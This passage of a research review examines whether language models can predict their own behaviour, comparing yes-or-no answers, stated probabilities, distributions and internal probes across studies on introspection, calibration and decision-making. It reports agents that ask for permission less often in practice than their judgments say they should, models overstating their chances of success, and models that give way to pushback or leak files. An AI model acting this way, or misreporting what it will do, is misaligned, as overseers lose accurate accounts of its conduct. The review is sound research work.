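In a further experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training contained no hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. It had therefore not just memorised how it used to behave.

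The calibration result is the most relevant to response formats. Binder and colleagues had trained each model only on its most likely answer, not on how likely that answer was. They then sampled each model's predictions repeatedly and compared their distribution with that of its actual replies. On a task about lists of animals, the average gap for Llama 70B fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 afterwards. The gap was 21.3 points for another model trained to predict Llama. Llama improved less on other kinds of question.

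The model gave one answer at a time, and the researchers built the distribution from many answers rather than asking the model to state it. In the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong about this work, one commenter explained the difference with a hidden function that returns random whole numbers. Anyone can find out how often the last digit is 7 by running the function many times, without knowing how it works. Stating the frequency without running the function requires knowing something about it. The commenter suggested asking the model for its three most likely answers and their probabilities. One of the researchers liked the idea but didn't expect it to change the strength of the evidence much. The difference matters a good deal for the question of formats, because a model whose sampled answers vary in the right proportions may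 still be unable to write those proportions down.

### Is the advantage just a model's similarity to itself?

Commenters in the same discussion were not surprised that a model predicts its own output better than another model does. One suggested that fine-tuning may simply teach the model to treat the hypothetical question as a rephrased direct question. If asked for the third letter of its reply to "What is the next country: Laos, Peru, Fiji?", it would answer as if asked "What is the third letter of the next country?" The same network produces the country whether the question is direct or hypothetical, so the answers would tend to match even without any self-knowledge.

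The researchers replied that the task involves more than rephrasing, since the model has to work out its reply and then extract a letter from it without writing anything in between. They also argued that if similarity were enough, models should predict themselves better even without training. Apart from Llama, the untrained models did not clearly do so, even though their actual behaviour differed a lot.

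These replies make it unlikely that the advantage is automatic, but it is still unclear what the advantage consists of. Binder and colleagues suspect that the trained model relies on self-simulation. That is close to what the commenter described, so much of the disagreement is about whether such a process counts as introspection. A model that predicts itself this way can only do so when it can work out the relevant part of its reply internally. Consistent with that limit, the models couldn't predict, for example, the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also brought no consistent improvement on tasks less like the training questions, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

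Another commenter noticed that the second model was asked about "you", although the correct answers described a different model, which might have confused it. The researchers later tested this by training GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 using questions that said "another model" instead of "you". Its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below the 48.6% GPT-4 achieved when predicting itself.

The same commenter thought accuracies below 50% were too low for a model with real access to its own workings. Part of the reply was that OpenAI's models vary even at temperature 0, so no predictor could be right every time. The reported accuracies are not corrected for this noise ceiling.

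### Games that don't ask for a self-report

A model may know something about itself but report it badly, or give a convincing report without having that knowledge. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tried to avoid both problems with games that a model can only play well by using what it knows about itself. He took the idea from experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure.

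In the Delegate Game, a model first sees examples of how well its teammate does. It then sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. A model that can judge its own chances should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman recorded which questions each of 17 models got right on its own, then tested the models in the game. The tests used science questions and general-knowledge questions, with a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each.

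A model could also do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. So Ackerman accounted for features such as the topic, the length of the question and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. He then measured how strongly a model's decision to answer still correlated with whether it had answered correctly before. Many models showed a correlation beyond chance, and newer ones tended to show a stronger one, but the highest for any model on any question set was 0.3.

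Correctness is a crude measure of a model's confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman measured how evenly the probability was spread over the multiple-choice options. A model that puts 95% on one option is more confident than one that puts 30% on each of three. This measure predicted the decision to delegate better than correctness did, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5.

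Some models' choices may understate how well they can predict their own performance. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than they should have, and some models delegated too little even to a teammate who had got every example right. Ackerman suggests that this tendency to answer comes from training. The models also changed their answers from the earlier test on nearly 30% of the questions they did not delegate, although the game gave them no reason to.

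The Second Chance Game is closer to the self-predictions in Binder and colleagues' study. Ackerman gives the model a question it has answered before, without its answer, and tells it, "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." To follow that instruction, the model has to work out what it would have answered and give a different answer. Ackerman sometimes gives this feedback even when the original answer was right.

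Models often change their answers just because the wording of a prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore also tells the model that its response was "lost in transmission" and asks it to choose again. If $c_0$ is the share of answers that change after this neutral message and $c_1$ is the share that change after the model hears it was wrong, the score is

$$\frac{c_1 - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

A model that changes 30% of its answers after the neutral message and 51% after being told it was wrong scores 0.3, where 1 is perfect. But a model can also raise its score without predicting its old answer. For example, a model that picks at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time.

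Recent models had modest success at this game. Some seemed to use strategies that required no self-knowledge, but none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for the results of OpenAI's GPT models. The pattern of success differed from that in the Delegate Game, and he concludes that anticipating one's own answer is a separate skill from judging one's confidence in it, and a rarer one.

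## Do stated probabilities predict behaviour better than yes-or-no answers?

No known study tests this directly. A direct test would ask the same models about the same situations in both formats, in separate conversations, and compare both sets of answers with what the models then did. Blandfort and Pawar come close, but they asked for percentages, ratings, counts or choices between two situations, not for yes-or-no answers. When models had only a description of the situation, their percentages correlated with their behaviour at 0.04, compared with 0.22 for their choices between two situations.

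Of the several other studies that cover part of this comparison, the closest had models predict customers' behaviour rather than their own. Asking for a written number gave much better probabilities than asking a yes-or-no question, but the ranking of customers was no better.

### A written number against the probability of "yes"

Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, studied language models that predict whether a shopper will do something, such as use a coupon. Most of the models had extra training on shopping data. Each prompt contained the shopper's purchase history and the details of the offer, and the researchers obtained predictions in three ways:

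1. They told the model to answer only YES or NO, and read the probability of YES from its computation.
2. They had the model write two to four sentences of reasoning first, then read the probability of YES in the same way.
3. They asked the model to write the likelihood as a number from 0 to 100 before giving any verdict.

The table shows one model's results on 2,000 cases from a grocery chain in Southeast Asia, where shoppers used the coupon in 19.9% of cases. The last two rows follow from that rate and involve no model.

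| Prediction | AUC | Brier score | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.697 | 0.469 | 76% |
| Probability of "yes" after reasoning | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21% |
| Written number | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22% |
| 19.9% for everyone | 0.500 | 0.159 | 19.9% |
| "No" for everyone | 0.500 | 0.199 | 0% |

The first and third methods ranked shoppers about equally well, but their Brier scores were very different. The probability of "yes" averaged 76%, although only a fifth of shoppers used the coupon, so the model would have scored better by predicting "no" for every shopper. The written number was, on average, close to the actual rate.

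In the first method, the researchers still read off a graded probability rather than a plain yes or no, but the average shows roughly how plain answers would have done. An average of 76% is only possible if at least 52% of the individual probabilities were above 50%. If the model had given its likelier answer each time, it would have said yes for at least 52% of shoppers, and at least 32% of its answers would have been wrong. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, those answers would have a Brier score of 0.32 or worse, more than twice that of the written number.

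Most of that advantage disappears if researchers apply the correction described earlier, replacing each "yes" and "no" with the measured rate among shoppers who got that answer. As long as those rates hold for new shoppers, the corrected answers' Brier score can be no worse than 0.159, the score from predicting 19.9% for everyone. The written number's score would be better by at most 0.01. The written number mainly helped by getting the general level right without any correction, which matters when there are no past outcomes to correct with.

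The benefit also depended on the model. The researchers had trained one model on records of earlier campaigns from the US grocery dataset they tested it on, and the probabilities it assigned to "yes" were already well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.104. Asking this model for a written number lowered its AUC by 0.046 and brought no improvement.

Models also wrote poor estimates of quantities that were missing from their training data. When Kraisingkorn and colleagues asked what share of customers a shop would lose by dropping a product, the models they had trained gave almost the same answer for every product. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked the cases well, but its estimates were too optimistic by about 17 percentage points. How often a model does something across many situations may also be missing from its training data, since few texts report such rates for particular models.

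Reasoning before answering made the rankings worse in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In the most extreme case, the model reasoned first and put all 380 customers in the same category. When the researchers instead read the probability of "yes" from the same model without reasoning, that probability ranked the customers with an AUC of 0.766. One likely cause is that the written reasoning often left out the best predictor, such as how often the shopper had used coupons before. Comparing formats can therefore be misleading if the model reasons before giving a percentage but not before saying yes or no.

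The main limitation for self-prediction is that these models had the relevant evidence, a shopper's record, in the prompt. A model predicting its own behaviour usually has no record of what it did before. The study shows that changing the format can greatly affect calibration when a model has such evidence, but not whether a model has enough information about its own behaviour to benefit.

### Yes-or-no predictions about the model itself

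Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested yes-or-no self-predictions in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They searched models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code and gave the wrong range for a function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

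They used these experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They used a claim as a true example if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as a false one if it had moved the rate by 15 points or less. The model sees its original response and the claim, which includes the original rate, and answers yes or no.

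The researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on claims about their own behaviour. Both then judged new claims much more accurately, even when the claims came from a different source of prompts. The models also improved at a task they were not trained on, in which the prompt contains a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint.

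Even so, the trained models may not have learned anything about themselves that another model couldn't. On the new claims, their AUCs were within 0.03 of those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same transcripts but had no such training. Karvonen and colleagues also repeated Binder and colleagues' test of whether a model predicts itself better than a second model does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

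This shows that yes-or-no answers can be informative about a model's behaviour, but the question suits the format unusually well. It sets a cutoff of 30 points, so the model doesn't have to guess how likely something must be before it should say yes. The researchers also left out edits that moved the rate by 15 to 50 points, where a yes or no would be hardest to get right. A percentage would add more if those cases were included, or if it mattered whether the change was 50 points or 90.

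The study includes predictions given as probabilities, but they come from other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a probability that a claim about Gemma was true, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82. Comparing these with the trained models' yes-or-no answers would reveal little about the effect of format, because the predictors, their training and the target models all differ. A fairer test would be to ask one of the Qwen models for both kinds of answer. The researchers have released their claims and trained models, so others could run this test.

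The researchers also tried a much more open format, training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new cases, the explanations helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones, because they included specific predictions that were often wrong.

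### Probabilities for a model's own choices

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did ask models for probabilities about themselves. They gave each model ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, A and B, and collected three sets of probabilities:

- The target: the model reasons step by step, then writes its probabilities of taking A and B. The researchers average these over ten runs.
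- The self-prediction: without reasoning, the model predicts the probabilities it would write after reasoning.
- The baseline: without reasoning, the model writes its probabilities of taking A and B, with no mention of predicting itself.

The baseline matters because a model could predict its later answer by giving its first reaction to the dilemma. If the self-prediction is no closer to the target than that first reaction, asking the model to predict itself adds nothing.

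The researchers measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If $p$ is the target and $q$ the prediction, it is

$$p_A \ln\frac{p_A}{q_A} + p_B \ln\frac{p_B}{q_B}.$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning. The divergence from this is about 0.03 for a self-prediction of 0.7 and about 0.19 for a first reaction of 0.5.

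For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the self-predictions were much closer to the target than the first reactions. The researchers also scored each model's predictions on this task, from 54% for Hermes 4 405B to 70% for Llama 3.3 70B. They don't define this percentage, so it may not be the share of correct predictions.

The bigger problem for comparing formats is that the self-prediction is scored against another stated probability. The model never has to choose, and the researchers don't count how often it picks A. A model might write 0.6 for A every time it reasons through a dilemma, yet pick A every time it has to choose. A self-prediction of 0.6 would then match the target exactly but be 40 percentage points below the rate at which the model picks A. The result shows that a model can predict what it will write after reasoning, which is a different skill from predicting how often it will do something.

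The improvement over the baseline may not require self-knowledge either. Naphade and colleagues found that the self-prediction prompt made another model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention more widely over the text. They suggest that this leads the model to analyse the dilemma more broadly and carefully. If so, a prompt asking how a careful person would decide might have had the same effect.

There is some evidence that the predictions are specific to each model. Across the study's four tasks, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The three tasks other than the dilemma question included predicting a particular word of the model's own reply and guessing a secret word from its own clues, so this average is weak evidence about stated probabilities in particular. The study also has no yes-or-no version of the dilemma question. An obvious version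 would ask which action the model will choose, then compare that answer and the stated probability with the model's actual choices.

### Does asking a model reveal its own probabilities?

As with Binder and colleagues' result, a model's advantage at predicting itself may come only from its similarity to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested for this with 21 open models, whose token probabilities can be read directly.

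They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and the other not. For each pair, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each sentence as text. They also asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and read the probabilities of its two answers. If the questions gave the model access to its own probabilities, the sentence it preferred when asked should usually have been the one it was more likely to write.

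Both methods identified the grammatical sentence well, but they often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa between them was around 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, two methods that are each right 85% of the time would agree on about 75% of pairs by chance. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on about 81%.

Song and colleagues then checked whether each model's answers matched its own sentence probabilities better than they matched other models' probabilities. Some of the other models were almost identical to it, such as versions with the same design and training data but a different random starting point. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, but it had no extra advantage in matching its own. The researchers reached the same conclusion in a second experiment on predicting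 the next word.

This makes Naphade and colleagues' cross-model result harder to interpret. They compared models from different companies, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which can behave differently for many reasons. A near-copy of each model might have predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

Song's team found that models' answers to questions were only weakly related to the probabilities behind their own text. This is a reason not to treat the probability of "yes" as a model's true estimate of what it will do. However, the team didn't ask any model to write a probability, and preferring one sentence to another is very different from deciding to leak a file.

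### Forced choices and neutral answers

Letting the model say that it has no clear preference also makes a yes-or-no question less crude. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mind the Gap* with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy.

They first asked each model which of two values should take priority when they conflict, and ranked the values by how often the model preferred them. They then gave the model up to 3,000 written dilemmas in which each possible action supported some of the values, and ranked the values again based on its choices. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

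In the basic version, the model had to pick a side in both the questions about values and the dilemmas. The researchers then added the options "equal" and "it depends", first only to the questions about values and then to both. They ignored these neutral answers when ranking the values.

Adding neutral options to the questions about values improved the match considerably. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models chose a neutral option in 48% to 100% of these questions. When a model has no preference between two values but must choose one, a small detail of the wording can decide the answer, and that answer counts as much in the ranking as a strong preference.

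The improvement fits the earlier argument for graded answers, and a probability could separate slight preferences from strong ones without discarding any answers. But the models in this study never gave probabilities. The improvement came from leaving out the weak preferences, so it doesn't show that models can report how strong their preferences are.

When the dilemmas also included the neutral options, the correlation fell close to zero or below for many models, because so many answers were neutral that the remaining choices no longer gave a reliable ranking. How accurate a self-description appears can therefore depend as much on how researchers record the behaviour as on how they ask about it. A test that forces an agent to act or refuse may give a different result from one that lets it ask the user first.

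Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the values into its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the choices of Anthropic's Claude models further away.

The choices in the dilemmas also might not count as behaviour. *Mind the Gap* calls them revealed preferences, but the model only says what it would do in a story. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises an earlier study with a similar design because the model had no reason to think it faced an actual choice. On that view, Mahajan's team compared two kinds of statement, one about abstract values and one about concrete situations. The results still show that the response options affect consistency, but they don't show whether neutral options help to predict what an agent does with real tools.

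### Equivalent questions can get different answers

A model's answers can change a lot between wordings that should mean the same thing, so comparing one yes-or-no question with one percentage question would not show which format predicts behaviour better. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured this effect of wording for decisions that AI agents face when working for a user. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and the proposed action is to delete a file permanently. The model has to choose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

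Pochampally presented 48 scenarios to ten models in five formats: a standard menu of four options, the same menu with the order varied, a shorter version, a version worded like a policy, and an open question with no options listed. None asked for a probability. How often a model chose to act differed between formats by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The format with the largest effect also varied from model to model.

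The more consistently a model answered when asked the same question repeatedly, the less the format affected it (rank correlation −0.73 across the ten models). This makes sense if wording matters most when a model is undecided. An exact probability should also have the greatest advantage over a yes or no in those cases, so the formats may be hardest to compare where comparing them would be most useful.

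In most of the study, the models judged what the agent should do rather than predicting their own actions. But Pochampally also turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models stopped to ask the user less often than they said the agent should. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but asked the user something in only 4.2% of the tasks.

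Several things besides the response format could have caused this drop. The task version didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and the model had to work out what to do. The models were never asked to predict their own behaviour, so the gap doesn't measure how badly they do it.

The judgments still helped predict in which scenarios a model would use the proposed tool more often. Within every model, the tool was used more in scenarios where the model more often chose to act in its judgments, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. But the judgments did not help predict which models would use the tool more. Models that chose to act more often in their judgments used it slightly less often in the tasks, although this pattern almost disappeared without the two Gemini models.

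Self-ratings have a similar weakness when researchers use them to compare models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-ratings on traits such as guardedness and verbosity with their behaviour. Self-rated guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with how guarded people judged the models to be, and self-rated verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. With 25 models these estimates are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that a graded scale is enough to make self-reports accurate.

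A direct comparison would need several wordings of both the yes-or-no question and the percentage question. If results differ by 20 points between wordings of the same format, a 5-point difference between the formats is little evidence of which format is better.

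## Which response format works best when a model predicts its own success?

When a model rates its confidence in an answer, dividing 100% among several candidate answers usually works better than stating one percentage. Much of the improvement comes from lowering ratings that are too high, and researchers can partly do that with simple arithmetic. Much less evidence exists on which format works best before the model has attempted the task.

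Researchers have studied predictions of success more than any other kind of self-prediction because success is easy to score. Exam questions have answer keys, and software can check whether a program works. But in many of these studies, the model judges an answer it has already given and can see. It makes a forecast only if it states its confidence before attempting the task.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied both models' confidence in a given answer and their forecasts of whether they would know the answer. To measure confidence, they showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability of the token "True". For forecasts, they trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer from the question alone. The models did fairly well at both, but their forecasts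 were less well calibrated on kinds of question they hadn't been trained to forecast.

### What chat training changed

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot makes its confidence less reliable. They compared six open models before and after this training, using the probability each model assigned to each option in multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped predictions of similar confidence, found the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were correct, and averaged the gaps. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.22 on average, although the models also got more questions right.

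The researchers then compared three formats. They presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked the model how confident it was. The table averages the results for the six chat-trained models. The last row is a fixed prediction made without a model.

| Format | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Seven-step rating, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
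| Percentage | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 25% for every option | 0 | 0.19 |

The token probability did best here. But Kraisingkorn and colleagues found the reverse with some of their shopping models, so neither format is better in general.

All three formats did worse on average than predicting 25% every time. The test is hard because three of every four answers are wrong and the models tended to endorse whichever answer was presented as their own. Only one of the four options could be right, but the models' confidence in them added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the format.

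Models were less confident in their answers when the researchers presented those answers as the user's. Confidence fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the token probability, 18 for percentages and 27 for ratings. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the drops were 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. The percentage question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may explain part of the drop in that format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest showing a model its answer as if the user had written it.

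### One percentage or a distribution

If a model's confidence in competing answers adds up to 300%, an obvious remedy is to ask for all the probabilities at once and require them to sum to 100%. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* compares this format with two simpler ones. In the first, the model gives one answer and its confidence in it. In the second, it gives two answers with a probability for each, but the probabilities need not be consistent with each other. The table shows the results for two models, averaged over three sets of multiple-choice questions.

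| Model | Format | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One confidence | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two answers | 0.734 | 0.178 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4.1 | Distribution | 0.760 | 0.136 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-4B | One confidence | 0.658 | 0.425 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3-4B | Two answers | 0.655 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distribution | 0.670 | 0.202 | 0.247 |

GPT-4.1 answered about 72% of the questions correctly, so stating 72% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of about 0.20. It did worse than that when it stated a single confidence, but better when it gave a distribution. Giving a distribution also greatly lowered the Brier score of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, but only to about what it would have scored by always stating its average accuracy.

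The researchers also removed parts of the prompt to find out which ones mattered. Without the instruction that the confidences must sum to 1, GPT-4.1's Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.236 and Qwen3-4B's from 0.247 to 0.393. The researchers then rescaled the confidences themselves by dividing each by the total, so that 90%, 60% and 30%, for example, would become 50%, 33% and 17%. This lowered the scores to 0.159 and 0.199, better than with the instruction.

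Most of the calibration benefit therefore came from rescaling the numbers, which needs no further information from the model. But the rescaled numbers were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on open-ended questions, where GPT-4.1's AUC was 0.674 instead of 0.718. Requiring a coherent distribution seems to improve how the model compares the alternatives. Removing the "None of the above" option worsened Qwen3-4B's Brier score on open-ended questions from 0.333 to 0.476.

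Training narrows the difference between the formats but doesn't remove it. The researchers rewarded models for correct answers and subtracted the squared error of their stated confidence. After this training, Qwen3-4B's Brier score on multiple-choice questions (lower is better) was 0.340 when it gave a single confidence and 0.228 when it gave a distribution.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

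A researcher with access to a model's internals can also estimate its chance of success without asking it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output) whether its answer would be correct.

The main test used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future news events. Some of the researchers work for Eternis, which makes the model. The probe and the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44%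 of the time.

This comparison favours the probe because it had learned from thousands of past outcomes, while the researchers used the stated numbers without correcting them. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they used past outcomes to correct the stated confidence too. For a model specially trained to state its confidence, the corrected numbers had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

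Probes may pick up information that a model leaves out of its stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. A clear gap remained after the researchers removed runs in which the model had written a probability in its reasoning. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining gap was too uncertain to show that the probe and stated confidence differed in how well they ranked runs.

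Confidence before reasoning was almost the same as confidence afterwards. Sarfati and colleagues made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately and compared its stated confidence with its confidence after reasoning. The rank correlation across questions was 0.90, and the immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. An early estimate loses little on these questions, whose prompts already contain relevant news articles. A long programming task may be different, since the model can discover obstacles as it works.

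### Correcting the scale

A simple correction for the news forecaster's errors would be to replace "93%" with 70% and "75%" with 44%. If those rates held for new questions, the Brier score would improve by about 0.05 in the first group and 0.10 in the second. This method, called remapping, replaces each stated number with the success rate of past answers given that number. It extends the earlier correction for yes-or-no answers. A common method, isotonic regression, also requires that a higher stated number never maps to a lower rate.

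Remapping helps when a model's confidence rises and falls with its success but is too high or too low overall. It can't help a model that gives 80% confidence for everything, because every answer maps to the same rate. It also hardly changes the ranking of predictions, so the AUC stays about the same.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used a similar correction for token probabilities. They gave GPT-4o four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of each option. The probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the underlying scores by 4.1, a number they chose using 1,000 separate questions. This turns a 99-to-1 preference between two options into about 3 to 1. The corrected probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.046, and the AUC stayed at 0.90.

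The four models in the study also rated their confidence on a ten-step verbal scale, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they were useful for predicting something else.

The researchers asked the questions again and let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 57% of them. In all four models, combining the verbal ratings with the token probabilities predicted which questions the model would decline better than the token probabilities alone, even after the researchers remapped the ratings with isotonic regression. A format that predicts a model's correctness less well can therefore still add information about what the model will do.

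### Forecasts before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their percentage chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in a single try. The models then attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers did not allow any reasoning, so that the models could not solve a task before making the forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

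In a second experiment, models were offered nine programming contracts one at a time and could accept or decline each. They gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks of which a model could solve half on average, so a model that accepted every contract would break even. Previous contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from its mistakes.

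All the models were still overconfident after nine contracts, but some made much better decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them, and its profits rose. It gave somewhat lower chances of success and became much more cautious about accepting, but it didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve. As with remapping, a change in the general level was enough to improve the outcome.

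Working longer on a task improved the models' predictions less than the researchers had expected. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems, using up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, they estimated their chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. After submitting their work, only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better than they had after the first step. Models that reasoned before responding did no better than the others.

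Barkan and colleagues asked only for percentages, so their study can't show whether a distribution or a rating would have produced better forecasts. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

### Do decisions follow the stated probability?

A stated probability implies a decision once the costs and benefits are known. Suppose an agent gains $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. If the probability of the event is $p$, betting on it is worthwhile when

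$$rp \ge 1-p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \ge \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

With $r = 4$, the agent should bet whenever its chance of success is above 20%. In the contract experiment, $r$ was 1, so a model maximizing its average profit should have accepted any task it had at least a 50% chance of solving.

In that experiment, each model's choices depended closely on whether its stated chance of success was above or below a cutoff, although the cutoffs suggested that the models were averse to risk. Their main problem was that the stated chances were too high. But each model stated its probability just before its decision, in the same reply, and may have chosen to match that number. The result therefore doesn't show that a probability stated in one conversation predicts a decision in another.

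In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this with separate prompts. Their models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the models stated a probability and made decisions under instructions that implied a particular cutoff.

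The researchers described each cutoff in three equivalent ways. For a cutoff of 20%, they told the model that it should act if the probability was above 20%, that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that it could bet one point to win four. A model that followed the instructions exactly would switch actions at the same probability in all three versions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came close to this, but weaker models often switched at the wrong point, and that point depended on how the choice was described. They tended to require a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet. Their stated probabilities still showed in which cases they were more likely to act. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all their other answers combined.

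A model can also be consistent without following the cutoff in its instructions. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given level. They estimated that with an instructed cutoff of 46%, it would still decline half the time when its corrected token probability was 80%. To predict its decisions, a researcher would have to measure the cutoff it actually uses.

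The reasoning a model writes can also change the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. A probability stated in one conversation can therefore differ from the one that guides the model's decision in another, even if both are sincere.

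### What carries over to conduct

A model's predictions about its conduct can also have the right ranking but the wrong scale. If its stated rates of leaking files rise and fall with its actual rates but are always too low, researchers can correct them using measured behaviour. The correction may go in the opposite direction from the one for success. Models overestimate how often they will succeed, but Llama-3.3-70B, which predicted that it would never give way to pushback, underestimated how often it would.

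Such a correction can fail in unfamiliar situations. When Sarfati and colleagues used their probe on questions from a different news source, its calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140. Researchers can adjust the correction for new exam questions by grading some of the answers, but they can't do this for behaviour that they can't reproduce in a test.

Asking for a distribution may help less when a model predicts its own actions than when it answers factual questions. When a model considers several answers to a factual question, evidence for one is evidence against the others, because only one can be right. A model asked whether it would delete a file has to estimate how often it would do so, and thinking of other things it might do doesn't necessarily reveal how often it does them. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 100% would still prevent it from giving high probabilities to several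 incompatible actions.

A model's success can also vary between runs, but the task offers clues to how likely success is, such as an obscure question or an unfamiliar programming library. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so a model can predict its exam results well without knowing much about how it differs from other models. It would need to know more about itself to predict whether it will break an airline's rules under pressure.

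## Does asking a model what it will do change what it does?

Asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. If something similar happens in language models, a self-prediction may come true partly because someone asked for it, and researchers could mistake this for self-knowledge.

### The effect in people

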